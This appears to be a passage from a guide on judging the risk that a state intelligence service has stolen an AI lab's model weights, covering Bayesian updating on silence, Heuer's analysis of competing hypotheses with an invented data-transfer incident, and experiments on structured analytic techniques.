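Suppose the author puts the chance of a theft during 2026 at 10% before considering that none has been discovered, and that 20% of such thefts would have been discovered by now. Among 1,000 labs in this position, the service would have stolen weights from 100, and 20 of those labs would know. Of the 980 labs that know of no theft, 80, or 8.2%, would have lost their weights.

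The same calculation in odds is shorter. Silence has a probability of 0.8 if there was a theft and 1 if there was not, assuming no false alarms:

odds after silence = odds before × (0.8 ÷ 1)

A year without bad news lowers the odds from 1:9 to 0.8:9, which reduces the estimated probability by less than two percentage points. The next table uses only hypothetical figures to show how the result changes with the chance of discovery.

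| Chance that a theft would have come to light | Silence multiplies the odds by | A 10% estimate becomes | A 40% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 8.2% | 35% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5.3% | 25% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1.1% | 6% |

"No known theft" is strong evidence of safety only in the bottom row, and a lab belongs in that row only if tests have shown that it would notice a theft.

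Nobody has published a discovery rate for thefts of model weights by states. The closest evidence is testimony from RAND's interviewees, many of whom said that most of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had not become public. No count supports this testimony, and it concerns publicity rather than detection. Someone had detected these attacks, possibly the victims themselves, who might have kept quiet. The testimony is therefore a good reason to give little weight to the absence of news stories about other labs, but a lab can't use it directly to estimate how often its own alarms would fail. It also leaves out any attacks that nobody noticed.

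RAND adds that most advanced intruders remain in a network for years before anyone discovers them. A theft from last month is therefore less likely to have come to light than one from three years ago.

The known cases are also a poor guide to what a state would do. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had irreversibly leaked. It cites a Meta model that leaked online and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed. People noticed these leaks because the models were circulating in public. An intelligence service that wanted an advantage from stolen weights would have good reason to keep its copy secret.

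A lab's failure to find traces of a break-in is not evidence that a first-rate intelligence service has been there, though some people treat it as such because they expect that kind of service to leave none. A lab that has never been robbed finds no traces either. Even if the service were certain to escape notice, finding no traces would multiply the odds of a break-in by 1 and leave the estimate unchanged.

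A year in which no theft comes to light can change what kind of theft the board should worry about. Suppose half of the possible thefts are careless, with a 35% chance of coming to light, and half are careful, with a 5% chance. The average is still 20%. After such a year, careful thefts make up 59% of the thefts that might have happened, up from 50%, although the chance that a careful theft took place has fallen slightly, from 5% to 4.8%.

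An unexplained gap in the logs, such as a missing week of access records, is some evidence of an intruder, because the lab is more likely to see a gap if an intruder deleted records than if there was no intruder. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the logging system loses data by itself, which the engineers can check.

The author should also avoid counting the same absence of evidence more than once. The lab has seen no alarm, the newspapers have reported no theft and the government has issued no warning, but the newspapers and the government might have learned of a theft only from the lab. Multiplying the odds by 0.8 three times would treat these as three independent chances of discovery, which is the same mistake as circular reporting. In the assessment itself, two sentences are enough: "We have found no evidence that the service copied the weights in 2026. We think we would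 have discovered only about one such theft in five by now, so this lowers our estimate only slightly."

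## Testing rival explanations with analysis of competing hypotheses

A year without a known theft gives the board little evidence. A suspicious event may give it more, but the event can have several possible causes, and the analysts have to choose between them. ICD 203 requires them to weigh plausible alternatives but doesn't prescribe a procedure. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, describe the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) as perhaps the best-known procedure.

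Richards Heuer, who developed analysis of competing hypotheses, started out in CIA operations. By 1975, CIA officers had argued for years over whether Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector, was genuine or a plant. *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, an article in the agency's journal, describes how Heuer feared that year that his position in the dispute would hold back his career, and a neighbour suggested he move to a unit that worked on analytic methods.

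Heuer set out the method in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his book *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He wrote that most analysts pick the answer that seems likeliest, check whether the evidence supports it, and stop if it does. But most of this evidence usually supports other answers too. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but not which illness the patient has. Heuer would say the temperature has little diagnosticity, meaning that it does not help distinguish one hypothesis from another.

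### Heuer's eight steps

1. List the hypotheses. A group of people with different backgrounds should collect every possibility before anyone judges how likely it is. More than seven may be unmanageable.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. This includes the analysts' own assumptions, and anything they would expect to see if a hypothesis were true but do not see.
3. Draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
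4. Refine the table. Reword, split or merge hypotheses, and remove evidence that does not distinguish between them, keeping a separate record of it.
5. Work down each column and try to reject the hypothesis. The one with the fewest inconsistencies is probably the most likely.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few items that decide it were wrong, misread or planted.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, and explain why the rejected ones failed.
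8. Name future observations that would change the judgment.

Heuer thought the third step differed most from the way analysts naturally work, because they usually take one hypothesis at a time and ask how well the evidence supports it. The fifth step also goes against habit, since people tend to look for support for what they already believe. Heuer argued that no amount of consistent evidence can prove a hypothesis, because the same evidence may fit another one, but a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject a hypothesis. He also distinguished unproven hypotheses, which have no evidence for them, from disproved ones, which have evidence against them. Analysts should keep unproven hypotheses on the list. For example, if they see no sign that an opponent is deceiving them and so reject the possibility, they will stop looking for signs of it.

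Heuer took the principle of rejecting hypotheses from the philosophy of science, and it may not transfer well to intelligence analysis. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, point out that one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white because that claim is universal. Intelligence hypotheses mostly concern particular events, so one inconsistent fact seldom rules them out.

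### A large transfer at night

The following incident and its numbers are invented. One night in February 2027, someone or something uses valid staff credentials to send a very large amount of data from the lab to a rented server that nobody on the security team recognises. Engineers find no malware on the machines involved. The data was encrypted, so they cannot tell whether it included the weights.

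The team considers three hypotheses:

- State intrusion (H1): the intelligence service broke in from outside and used credentials it had stolen.
- Insider (H2): an employee sent the files deliberately.
- Misconfigured backup (H3): an automatic job running under an employee's account copied files to the wrong address.

The hypotheses must not overlap, so the team has to decide where to put an employee the service has recruited. The team counts such an employee as an insider. The probability of H1 is therefore only part of the probability that the service was involved.

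| Evidence | State intrusion (H1) | Insider (H2) | Misconfigured backup (H3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large transfer at night | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Valid staff credentials | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| No malware found | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Unknown rented server | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| **Number of inconsistencies** | **0** | **0** | **1** |

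Backups often run at night and move a lot of data. The use of an employee's account fits all three explanations, because a state can steal a password, an employee already has one, and the backup job uses an employee's account. The lack of malware also fits all three, since neither an insider nor a backup needs it and a skilled intruder can manage with the tools already on the machine. Only the server counts against any of the explanations. It counts against the backup, because the lab's backups should go to addresses the team knows.

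An analyst who follows Heuer's fifth step will rank the backup explanation last and leave the state and insider explanations tied. The lab might then suspend the employee whose account made the transfer, or call a government agency, before anyone checks the backup settings.

### The same incident by Bayes' rule

To apply Bayes' rule, the analyst takes the probability of each hypothesis before seeing the evidence and multiplies it by how likely each item of evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. The hypothesis's new probability is its result divided by the sum of the results for all the hypotheses.

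The prior probabilities here come from a base rate. Suppose the team has investigated several hundred alerts about data leaving the network and traced 95% of them to misconfigured backups, 4% to insiders and 1% to state intrusions. These figures have to cover alerts of every size and hour, because if the team had counted only large transfers at night, it would be using that evidence twice.

| | State intrusion (H1) | Insider (H2) | Misconfigured backup (H3) |
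|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 1% | 4% | 95% |
| Large transfer at night | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Valid staff credentials | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.9 |
| No malware found | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Unknown rented server | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| All four items together | 0.168 | 0.325 | 0.0132 |
| Prior × evidence | 0.00168 | 0.01300 | 0.01257 |
| **New probability** | **6%** | **48%** | **46%** |

Each number in the middle rows answers the question "If this hypothesis were true, how likely would we be to see this?" For the insider, the last step is

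0.01300 ÷ (0.00168 + 0.01300 + 0.01257) = 48%.

The backup explanation, which came last in the ACH table, is now nearly as likely as the insider explanation, and the state intrusion is much less likely than either.

Most of the difference comes from the base rate. Before the incident, a backup was about 24 times as likely as an insider to cause an alert. The four items of evidence together favour the insider by a factor of about 25, which almost cancels this out. If the team had started with all three hypotheses equally likely, the same evidence would have led to probabilities of 64% for the insider, 33% for the state intrusion and 3% for the backup.

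The rest comes from the strength of the evidence, which isn't recorded when an item is marked only as "consistent". The absence of malware is consistent with both a state intrusion and an insider, but in this example it is almost twice as likely if an insider was responsible. An analyst following Heuer's fourth step would have deleted that row, along with the rows for the transfer and the credentials, because none of them counts against any hypothesis. Without those three rows, Bayes' rule gives the state intrusion 10%, the insider 30% and the backup 60%. Each deleted item was weak evidence, but together they were enough to change which explanation came first.

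Mandel and colleagues object that ACH does not define "consistent" clearly. It could mean that the evidence is probable if the hypothesis is true, that the hypothesis is probable given the evidence, or just that the two seem to belong together. They also criticise a common version of the method in which analysts score each item from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent) but count only the negative scores. A hypothesis with four strongly supporting items and one strongly conflicting item (2, 2, 2, 2, −2) then ranks below one with almost no evidence either way (0, 0, 1, 0, −1).

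Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) note in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* that ACH and Bayes' rule diverge under some conditions, such as when the prior probabilities are far from equal. Security alerts meet this condition because most have mundane causes. In an experiment by Dhami and colleagues that supplied the base rates, 3 of 25 analysts trained in ACH used them, compared with 13 of 25 without the training.

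The Bayesian calculation multiplies the numbers in a column, which is correct only if the items are independent, assuming the hypothesis is true. For example, if the service did break in, the chance of finding malware must be the same whether or not it used valid credentials. That is doubtful, because an intruder with a working password has less need of malware. If the chance of finding no malware is 0.8 for such an intruder, rather than 0.5, the state's share rises from 6% to almost 10%.

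The result also depends heavily on the estimated 5% chance that a misconfigured backup would go to an unknown rented server. If that chance is 1%, the probability of the backup explanation falls to 15%, and if it is 10%, the probability rises to 63%. The team should therefore not give much weight to the insider explanation's two-point lead. It has somewhat better grounds for saying that the chance of deliberate theft is around one in two, and that the engineers should find out where files went in past backup mistakes.

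ACH led the team to the right item, the unknown server. It is by far the strongest evidence in both tables, and Heuer's sixth step calls for questioning it. But the ACH table alone doesn't show that this evidence is strong enough to offset most of a 95% base rate, yet too weak to decide between the hypotheses.

### Can ACH take base rates into account?

Heuer knew about the problem and gave an example of it four chapters after describing ACH. During the Vietnam War, a fighter plane fires on an American reconnaissance aircraft at twilight, and the pilot identifies the fighter as Cambodian. Tests show that the pilot identifies such planes correctly 80% of the time. But 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. In 100 such encounters, the pilot would correctly report 12 Cambodian planes and mistake 17 Vietnamese planes for Cambodian ones. The chance that this fighter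 was Cambodian is therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%.

A defender of ACH can find several replies in Heuer's own text. One is that analysts may enter background knowledge as evidence. The team could add a row to its table for the fact that backups cause 95% of alerts, and mark it as inconsistent with a state intrusion and an insider. Each hypothesis then has one inconsistency, so all three tie. If the team gives the state intrusion a double mark because it is the rarest cause, the insider and the backup tie for first and the state intrusion comes last, much as in the Bayesian result.

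That agreement is partly luck. If backups caused only 60% of alerts, insiders 30% and states 10%, an analyst might well put the same marks in the new row, since backups would still be the most common cause and states the least common. But by Bayes' rule, the probability that a backup caused the alert would now be less than 7%, and the probability that an insider did would be about 80%.

Heuer also allowed analysts to fill the table with probabilities instead of marks. For each cell, they would estimate how likely they would be to see the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule requires this estimate, so the reply partly answers the objection. But the chapter gives no rule for combining the probabilities. An analyst can meet the objection by adding a row for the base rate and multiplying down each column, but is then applying Bayes' rule, with the ACH table as a convenient layout.

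Heuer's most general reply would be that the count of inconsistencies is only a rough ranking. "You, not the matrix, must make the decision," he wrote in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Analysts who disagree with the result have presumably left something out and should add it. An engineer who has spent years tracking down misdirected backups would see what was missing at once, but a new analyst who has never seen one would find nothing wrong with the table. None of the eight steps would require that analyst to look up how often backups are misdirected.

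Another practical difficulty is that many events have no base rate. Heuer wrote that most intelligence judgments concern one-of-a-kind situations, for which nobody can calculate a statistical probability. That fairly describes a state stealing a leading model's weights, but not backup errors, which a lab can count. Even for the rare event, a rough prior with a stated range is better than none, because an analyst who leaves out the prior treats a state intrusion and a backup error as equally likely at the start.

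Heuer recommended Bayesian analysis for revising a judgment without staying too close to the original estimate. He cited CIA work from 1972 that applied it to intelligence questions, including the border dispute between China and the Soviet Union.

Other arguments for ACH do not depend on its arithmetic. Two people who disagree about the transfer can compare their tables and find the row where their judgments differ, and an auditor can later see what the team considered. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, list this openness among the main benefits claimed for structured techniques in general. They also report a critique that ACH is cumbersome, relies on a very large number of judgments with unstated assumptions, and can make analysts overlook context. Many of the practitioners they interviewed thought structured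 techniques took too long, while supporters replied that early use saves time in editing later. A four-row table takes minutes, but one with sixty items and six hypotheses requires 360 judgments, and the last hundred may well be careless.

*Applying Epistemology to Intelligence Analysis* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, raises a more basic objection. It criticizes Heuer for concentrating on psychology, because avoiding bias does not by itself show that a conclusion follows from the evidence. The article argues for abductive reasoning, or inferring the explanation that best accounts for the facts. For the night-time transfer, the team would still have to decide how much weight to give a more common cause against an explanation that fits the facts neatly.

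For a lab, the sensible compromise is to keep Heuer's steps for collecting hypotheses and evidence and for questioning the decisive items, but to replace the marks with probabilities and put the base rate in the top row. How the team words the base rate may matter too. In the fighter-plane problem, people tend to ignore the base rate when told that 85% of the planes are Vietnamese. They give the 85% figure more weight when told that the two air forces are the same size but Vietnamese planes carry out 85% of the attacks, because this suggests a cause. People in a meeting will probably be more influenced by "Our backup jobs send files to the wrong address about twice a month" than by "95% of alerts are backups".

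The team should also expect the exercise to make the unusual explanation seem more likely. Heuer noticed that analysts who work through an unlikely scenario in detail usually take it a little more seriously afterward, because it becomes easier to imagine. He mostly welcomed this effect because it reduces overconfidence. But if the team starts by giving a state intrusion a 1% chance, then spends an afternoon imagining how an intelligence service might have done it, its estimate could rise several times over without any new evidence.

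### Investigating break-ins and attributing them

Security teams have also adopted ACH. Just Hacking, a training company, teaches it to analysts who study hackers, to correct habits such as following whoever speaks first in a meeting. The company sells the course, so its material is better evidence that people teach the method than that it works.

In *Iterative Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to Overcome Cognitive Biases in Cyber Decision-Making*, Lemay and Leblanc propose a version of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) for teams responding to security incidents. They name the base-rate fallacy as one of the biases that damage such work. They recommend appointing a devil's advocate and repeating ACH, so that each round can guide the investigation towards evidence that would conclusively disprove a hypothesis.

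This fits a computer network better than most intelligence problems, because a security team can often get new evidence the same day, while an analyst studying a foreign government may have to wait months for the next report. After the night-time transfer, the team could search every backup job's settings for the unknown server's address. Suppose that 95% of misdirected backups leave the wrong address in the settings, and that neither an intruder nor an insider would put it there. If the address is present, the backup is the explanation. If it is missing, the backup's probability drops from 46% to 4%, while the insider's rises to 85% and the state's to 11%. This check changes the probabilities more than the three weakest items of evidence combined.

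The team should still ask whether someone could have faked the result. An intruder who controlled the backup system might add the address to the settings to make a theft look like an accident. Some hypotheses are also much easier to disprove than others. Travel records might show that the employee whose account made the transfer was on a flight without internet access, which would clear that person, though not a colleague who knew the password. No comparable record could rule out a careful state intruder. A team that keeps eliminating hypotheses may therefore end up blaming a state only because it couldn't disprove that one.

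ACH suits attribution, the work of identifying who was behind a break-in, because there are usually several suspects and the same evidence bears on all of them. If the team concludes that outsiders made the transfer, it might compare the intelligence service with another country's service and a criminal group. Heuer suggested noting in the table how easily someone could have concealed or faked each item. This is especially useful in attribution because attackers can set a computer's clock to another time zone or leave comments in a foreign language with almost no effort.

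A hypothetical example shows how much the note can matter. Investigators find a hacking tool that the service has used before. They think there is a 40% chance of finding it if the service was responsible. If nobody else has ever had the tool, the chance of finding it after an attack by another group might be 1%, and the discovery multiplies the odds that the service was responsible by 40. If someone published the tool online last year, that chance might be 10%, and the discovery multiplies the odds by only 4. An analyst who marks the tool as "consistent" with the service in both cases fails to record this tenfold difference in the strength of the evidence.

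Published attributions that include such a table are hard to find, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether companies and agencies that use ACH name the right attacker more often than those that don't.

### Past events and hidden capabilities

Artner and colleagues list which structured technique suits which kind of problem as an open question. Still, there is good reason to expect ACH to work better on "What happened?" than on "What could they do?", because an event leaves traces and different causes tend to leave different ones. For example, an analyst can look for the job that ran a misdirected backup, or for signs that a thief moved the data out and put it somewhere.

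A capability that a service keeps secret and has not used may leave no trace, so a table full of evidence can look thorough and still barely separate two hypotheses about what the service can do. For example, the analyst writing the lab's assessment may want to know whether the service could mount an OC5 operation, the largest class on RAND's scale, or nothing above OC4. The service's known break-ins were all OC4 operations, but a service with OC5 resources would save them for a few targets and hide their use well. Its government has called AI a priority, but so have many others. A report that the service used a previously unknown software flaw is slightly more helpful. If the chance of such a report is 90% for a service with OC5 resources and 60% for one without, the report multiplies the odds that the service has them by 1.5, which raises an estimate of 10% to 14%.

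Heuer's example of India raises the same difficulty. In 1998 India tested nuclear weapons after the US intelligence community had reported no indication that it would do so soon. Heuer argued that analysts using ACH would certainly have included the hypothesis that India was preparing a test and hiding the preparations. He thought that having to ask whether India had the motive and means to hide them, and whether American intelligence could have detected them anyway, would have made analysts more alert to the danger. That is plausible, but he was writing after the test. The benefit he describes also comes from listing the hypothesis and asking what evidence to expect, not from counting inconsistencies, since well-hidden preparations would have produced very few.

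To show how the method handles questions about intentions, Heuer used made-up evidence on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein was worthless as evidence, because he might say the same thing whatever he planned. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would have been useful, because they were more likely if Iraq was preparing something. For an AI lab, the equivalent of the broadcasts might be repeated contact from people posing as recruiters, aimed at the forty employees who can read the weights. A government's speech about the importance of AI would be closer to Saddam's statement.

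The author can therefore use ACH to test explanations for the February transfer, and perhaps for signs that the service is preparing an attempt. The service's past operations, experts who have seen its work, and a hired team that tests the lab's defences are better sources than ACH on what the service could do if it tried.

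## What experiments show about structured techniques

US intelligence agencies taught ACH for years with little testing. A 2009 government training manual calls it "highly effective" for absorbing large amounts of data, but Mandel and colleagues point out that the manual cites no evidence for this. ACH's weakness with base rates is a reason to expect errors, but it doesn't show how often analysts make them or whether they would do better without a technique. Answering those questions requires experiments that give the same problem to people who use ACH and people who don't.

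In January 2000 Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches and found that it had significant advantages, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2006). Later results are mostly less favourable. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024) covers six experiments and concludes that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgment and may harm it, though parts of it may help. Mandel co-wrote the review and several of the papers it covers, so the experiments are worth examining directly.

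### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

Heuer designed ACH partly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Lehner, Adelman and colleagues (2008), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested ACH on 24 professionals, half of whom had experience in intelligence analysis. The evidence arrived in stages and favoured different explanations at different stages. A biased person who starts confident in one explanation will tend to read later evidence as supporting it, so the researchers measured how closely early confidence correlated with later readings of the evidence.

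ACH weakened this link among people with no analytic experience. It had no such effect on the experienced analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with, and it did not seem to make people more willing to abandon their first choice. The experiment is weak evidence for either the benefit or its absence, because its four groups averaged six people each and some participants who were supposed to work without ACH already knew it.

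Dhami and colleagues describe another small study from 2008, by Convertino and colleagues, in which nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. Every group showed confirmation bias, and it was stronger when members started with similar beliefs. Since no group worked without ACH, the study can't show whether ACH helped, but the result is a reason for a lab to include people who disagree.

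In 2019 Whitesmith used an intelligence scenario to test whether ACH reduced confirmation bias or serial position effects, in which the weight people give evidence depends on when they read it. Karvetski and Mandel report that it reduced neither. Whitesmith argues that studies of these biases with fewer than 50 participants do not necessarily lack statistical power. That is fair for large effects, but a study that small could easily miss a modest one.

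Another possibility is that many people have little confirmation bias to remove. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Maegherman and colleagues with 191 law students, who could collect more evidence about a suspect. Some learned ACH and the rest only read about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might incriminate him.

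The 2024 paper also reports a test of 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. About two thirds weighed both supporting and conflicting evidence, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% only on conflicting evidence.

The same researchers tested the layout of the ACH table in an experiment with 161 university staff and students. Each person saw two hypotheses and twelve items of evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent. The researchers arranged the marks so that anyone who counted only the supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A, and anyone who took account of the conflicting evidence would choose B.

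| Layout | Chose A, as if counting only supporting evidence |
|---|---|
| Hypotheses across the top, evidence down the side (as in ACH) | 62% |
| Evidence across the top, hypotheses down the side | 39% |
| A paragraph of text for each hypothesis | 67% |

The researchers suggest that people find it easier to read along a row and finish one hypothesis before starting the next. Layout made no difference to how well people allowed for the credibility of the evidence. A lab can easily swap the rows and columns of its table, so it may as well try this. However, the result comes from one experiment, mostly with young students, and sixty items of evidence won't fit across a page.

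### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most informative test of accuracy involved 50 British intelligence analysts, who had been in the job for 14 months on average. Half of them, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then used it on a problem. The others solved the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards. Mandel and colleagues studied the probabilities the analysts gave, and Dhami and colleagues studied the analysts' written working. Because both papers draw on the same experiment, counting them as two independent tests would be circular reporting.

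The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captive belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and had twelve clues about the captive, such as his age group and the languages he spoke. For each clue, they also knew the percentage of each tribe that fitted it. If the clues are independent, Bayes' rule gives the four tribes probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

| Result | ACH group | Untrained group |
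|---|---|---|
| Identified all twelve clues | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Checked whether a changed assumption would alter the conclusion | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Correlation between ratings of the clues and their real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Sum of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
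| Final conclusion matched the analyst's own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The ACH group worked more thoroughly and was much better at telling useful clues from useless ones, but its answers were no better. Analysts in the untrained group who rated the clues well also tended to give more accurate probabilities, while the two skills were almost unrelated in the ACH group. Mandel and colleagues speculate that ACH keeps analysts focused on one clue at a time and then leaves them with a crude rule for combining the clues.

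Each group had only 25 people, so the differences in the sums and the average errors could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that ACH failed to help than that it did harm.

Both groups would have been more accurate if they had ignored all twelve clues and given each tribe 25%, which would have produced an average error of about 13 points. Copying the population shares (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) would have reduced the error to about 10. The analysts were off by 21 or 26 points, depending on the group. Few of the ACH group used the population shares at all, which probably added more to their error than any mistake in reading the clues.

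Most of the 25 analysts did not apply ACH as prescribed, so a defender of the technique could object that they didn't use it. Five followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis, while 19 also counted the evidence in favour. Only one applied the scoring scale consistently. The experiment therefore tested what analysts do with ACH after half a day's training, and a lab that sends its staff on a short course should expect similar results.

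### When the evidence is uncertain

The tribe problem gave exact percentages, which threat analysts almost never have, so Karvetski and Mandel tried something closer to real reports. They had 227 Canadian graduates, recruited online, play analysts in six graffiti cases and judge whether each suspect was a gang member or a street artist. A background check described one answer as "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants had letter and number grades for reliability and credibility.

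These cases had no single correct probability, because people interpret "likely" differently. Participants first assigned their own numbers to the words and grades, and the researchers checked whether their later answers were consistent with those numbers and with each other. ACH did not improve consistency on any of these checks. Some cases were mirror images of each other, so a consistent person would have swapped the two probabilities. ACH users were off by 22 points on average and the others by 18, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

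ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim from an informant they thought was as likely to be wrong as right should not have affected the result, but in their tables such claims had about a third of the effect of a perfectly reliable one. An author who enters an anonymous rumour about the intelligence service in a table and marks it as weak may still let it affect the estimate.

Replacing the ACH marks with Bayes' rule does not guarantee better answers. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a step-by-step method based on Bayes' rule and found that neither made people more accurate. This is a reason not to expect too much from a Bayesian table for the February transfer, since people still have to supply its numbers.

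Short training has had better results. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, taught 43 analysts to lay out a problem as branching counts of cases before calculating, like the 1,000 labs in the calculation about undiscovered thefts. The share of analysts who, on all eight problems, chose the answer they had rated more probable rose from 53% before the lesson to 83% after it. The second test came straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show whether the improvement lasts.

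### Correcting and averaging the numbers

The largest gains came from changing the analysts' probabilities after they had finished. If exactly one of several explanations must be true, the probabilities of those explanations have to add up to 100%. When they don't, someone can correct the numbers without knowing anything about the case.

Suppose an analyst considers the three explanations for the February transfer separately and gives them probabilities of 32%, 48% and 80%, which total 160%. The analyst could bring the total to 100% by dividing each number by 1.6 or by subtracting 20 points from each.

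| Explanation | Analyst's answer | Divided by 1.6 | Less 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| State intrusion | 32% | 20% | 12% |
| Insider | 48% | 30% | 28% |
| Misconfigured backup | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| **Total** | **160%** | **100%** | **100%** |

Subtraction changes the original answers as little as possible, measured by the sum of the squared changes, but it needs an adjustment if a number would fall below zero. When Mandel and colleagues applied it to the tribe problem, the average error across all 50 analysts fell from 23 points to 15. Division would have reduced the error to 13 points. Subtraction also removed nearly all of the difference between the ACH group and the untrained group.

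Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts then reduced the error to 9 points, 61% below its starting level. A lab can benefit from averaging the answers of just two or three analysts. Going from one person to two significantly raised the chance of a smaller error, as did going from two to three, but adding a fourth or fifth made no significant difference.

These percentages make the remedies look better than they are. When Mandel and colleagues applied the same correction to random numbers, the error fell from 33 points to 21, about the same proportion. Correcting a set of probabilities that are all too high brings them into a sensible range, but it can't show which explanation is right, and neither method in the table changes their order. Averaging the analysts' answers also made the ranking of the tribes more accurate, which averaging random answers did not. Even so, the corrected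 average of 50 analysts had an error only slightly below the 10 points that anyone could have achieved by copying the population shares.

Averaging also works poorly when everyone makes the same mistake. If three colleagues all believed a security vendor's mistaken report, their average will contain the vendor's full error. The British analysts worked alone, and a lab should likewise have each person write down a number before the meeting. Using ACH beforehand may also reduce the benefit of averaging. In the 2020 experiment by Karvetski and colleagues, averaged answers were more accurate before people used ACH than after, and the advantage grew with group size.

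Recalibration in the narrower sense means adjusting probabilities that are habitually too cautious or too bold. It could be useful, since Karvetski and Mandel's participants gave probabilities that were an average of 13 points from 50%, when their own readings of the evidence implied 33 points. But a lab has to score many past forecasts before it knows which way to adjust, and by how much. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, also recommend choosing better forecasters, training them, letting them use finer distinctions between probabilities, and combining their answers statistically. Mandel (2019), however, advises some scepticism towards the claim that an internal US intelligence prediction market beat ordinary analysis because it pooled many people's views.

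### Other structured techniques

In 2017 Stephen Coulthart reviewed the evidence for twelve core structured techniques and judged that ACH was effective and had "a highly credible evidence base". Mandel and colleagues reject this verdict, arguing that the studies were small, often lacked a suitable comparison group and rarely measured accuracy. They add that Lehner's experiment found a benefit only for people who weren't analysts.

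Few experiments compare one technique with another. In work that Dhami and colleagues summarise, 27 junior engineers used a method of mapping links, a method of extracting and weighting information, or ACH. ACH was not consistently better than the other two at helping them generate hypotheses or choose a well-supported one, but neither of those methods is mainly for testing hypotheses.

In 2018, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock made a broader criticism of all structured techniques. They accused intelligence agencies of "noise neglect", which means worrying about bias but ignoring the random variation that a technique can add at each step. Chang and Tetlock had also warned that a technique might overcorrect, making overconfident analysts underconfident.

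An example adapted from Mandel and colleagues shows how analysts who agree about the evidence can reach different conclusions because they use the scoring scale differently. Three analysts agree that five facts count mildly against an insider and that three facts count somewhat more strongly against a state intrusion. The scale has only −1 and −2 for conflicting evidence, and the analysts disagree about when a fact deserves −2. All of them score each of the five facts against the insider −1, for a total of −5. One scores each of the three facts against a state intrusion −2, for a total of −6, and so favors the insider. Another scores them −2, −2 and −1, which makes a tie. The third scores each of them −1, for a total of −3, and so favors the state intrusion.

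Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in Intelligence*, still think agencies could judge much better if they changed how they try to correct analysts' judgment. Experiments do support some simpler methods. In work that Dhami and colleagues cite, people were less likely to dismiss conflicting evidence after imagining how they would have reacted if the same evidence had supported their view. Playing a training game once, with feedback on the player's own mistakes, reduced confirmation bias for at least two months.

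A looser technique may also suit people better than a fixed sequence of steps. Stromer-Galley and colleagues asked American graduates to work through problems online either unaided, with a step-by-step technique, or with a flexible method called TRACE. The TRACE users produced the best reasoning. The step-by-step technique resembled ACH, but it had no table and let people count supporting evidence. The experiment graded the quality of the reasoning, so it doesn't show that TRACE users would give more accurate probabilities.

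### What accuracy tests leave out

Heuer thought accuracy was the wrong measure. In a December 2009 lecture to the National Academies, he argued that a probability is hard to mark as right or wrong and that the quality of the analysis was a better test. His argument has some merit, because a board can question the reasoning behind a well-argued estimate of 20% but has no reasoning to examine when it receives only a number, even a more accurate one.

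Accuracy tests also can't measure the value of the audit trail that an ACH table leaves. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommended the method for controversial issues partly because of this audit trail, but the analysts' written work in the tribe experiment casts some doubt on its value. Nine of the 25 ACH users gave a final conclusion that didn't match their own revised table. Those nine tables would have shown an auditor what the analysts considered, but would have misled the auditor about why they reached their conclusions. The lab can address this by requiring the author to explain any difference between the table and the conclusion.

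Structured techniques may also help analysts consider more possibilities. Artner, Girven and Bruce read about sixty intelligence products from 2013 and 2014 for RAND, and found that those using structured techniques generally covered more possible outcomes and implications. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because analysts may have chosen the techniques for questions that already had many plausible answers. The tribe experiment couldn't test this benefit, because it gave everyone the complete list of hypotheses.

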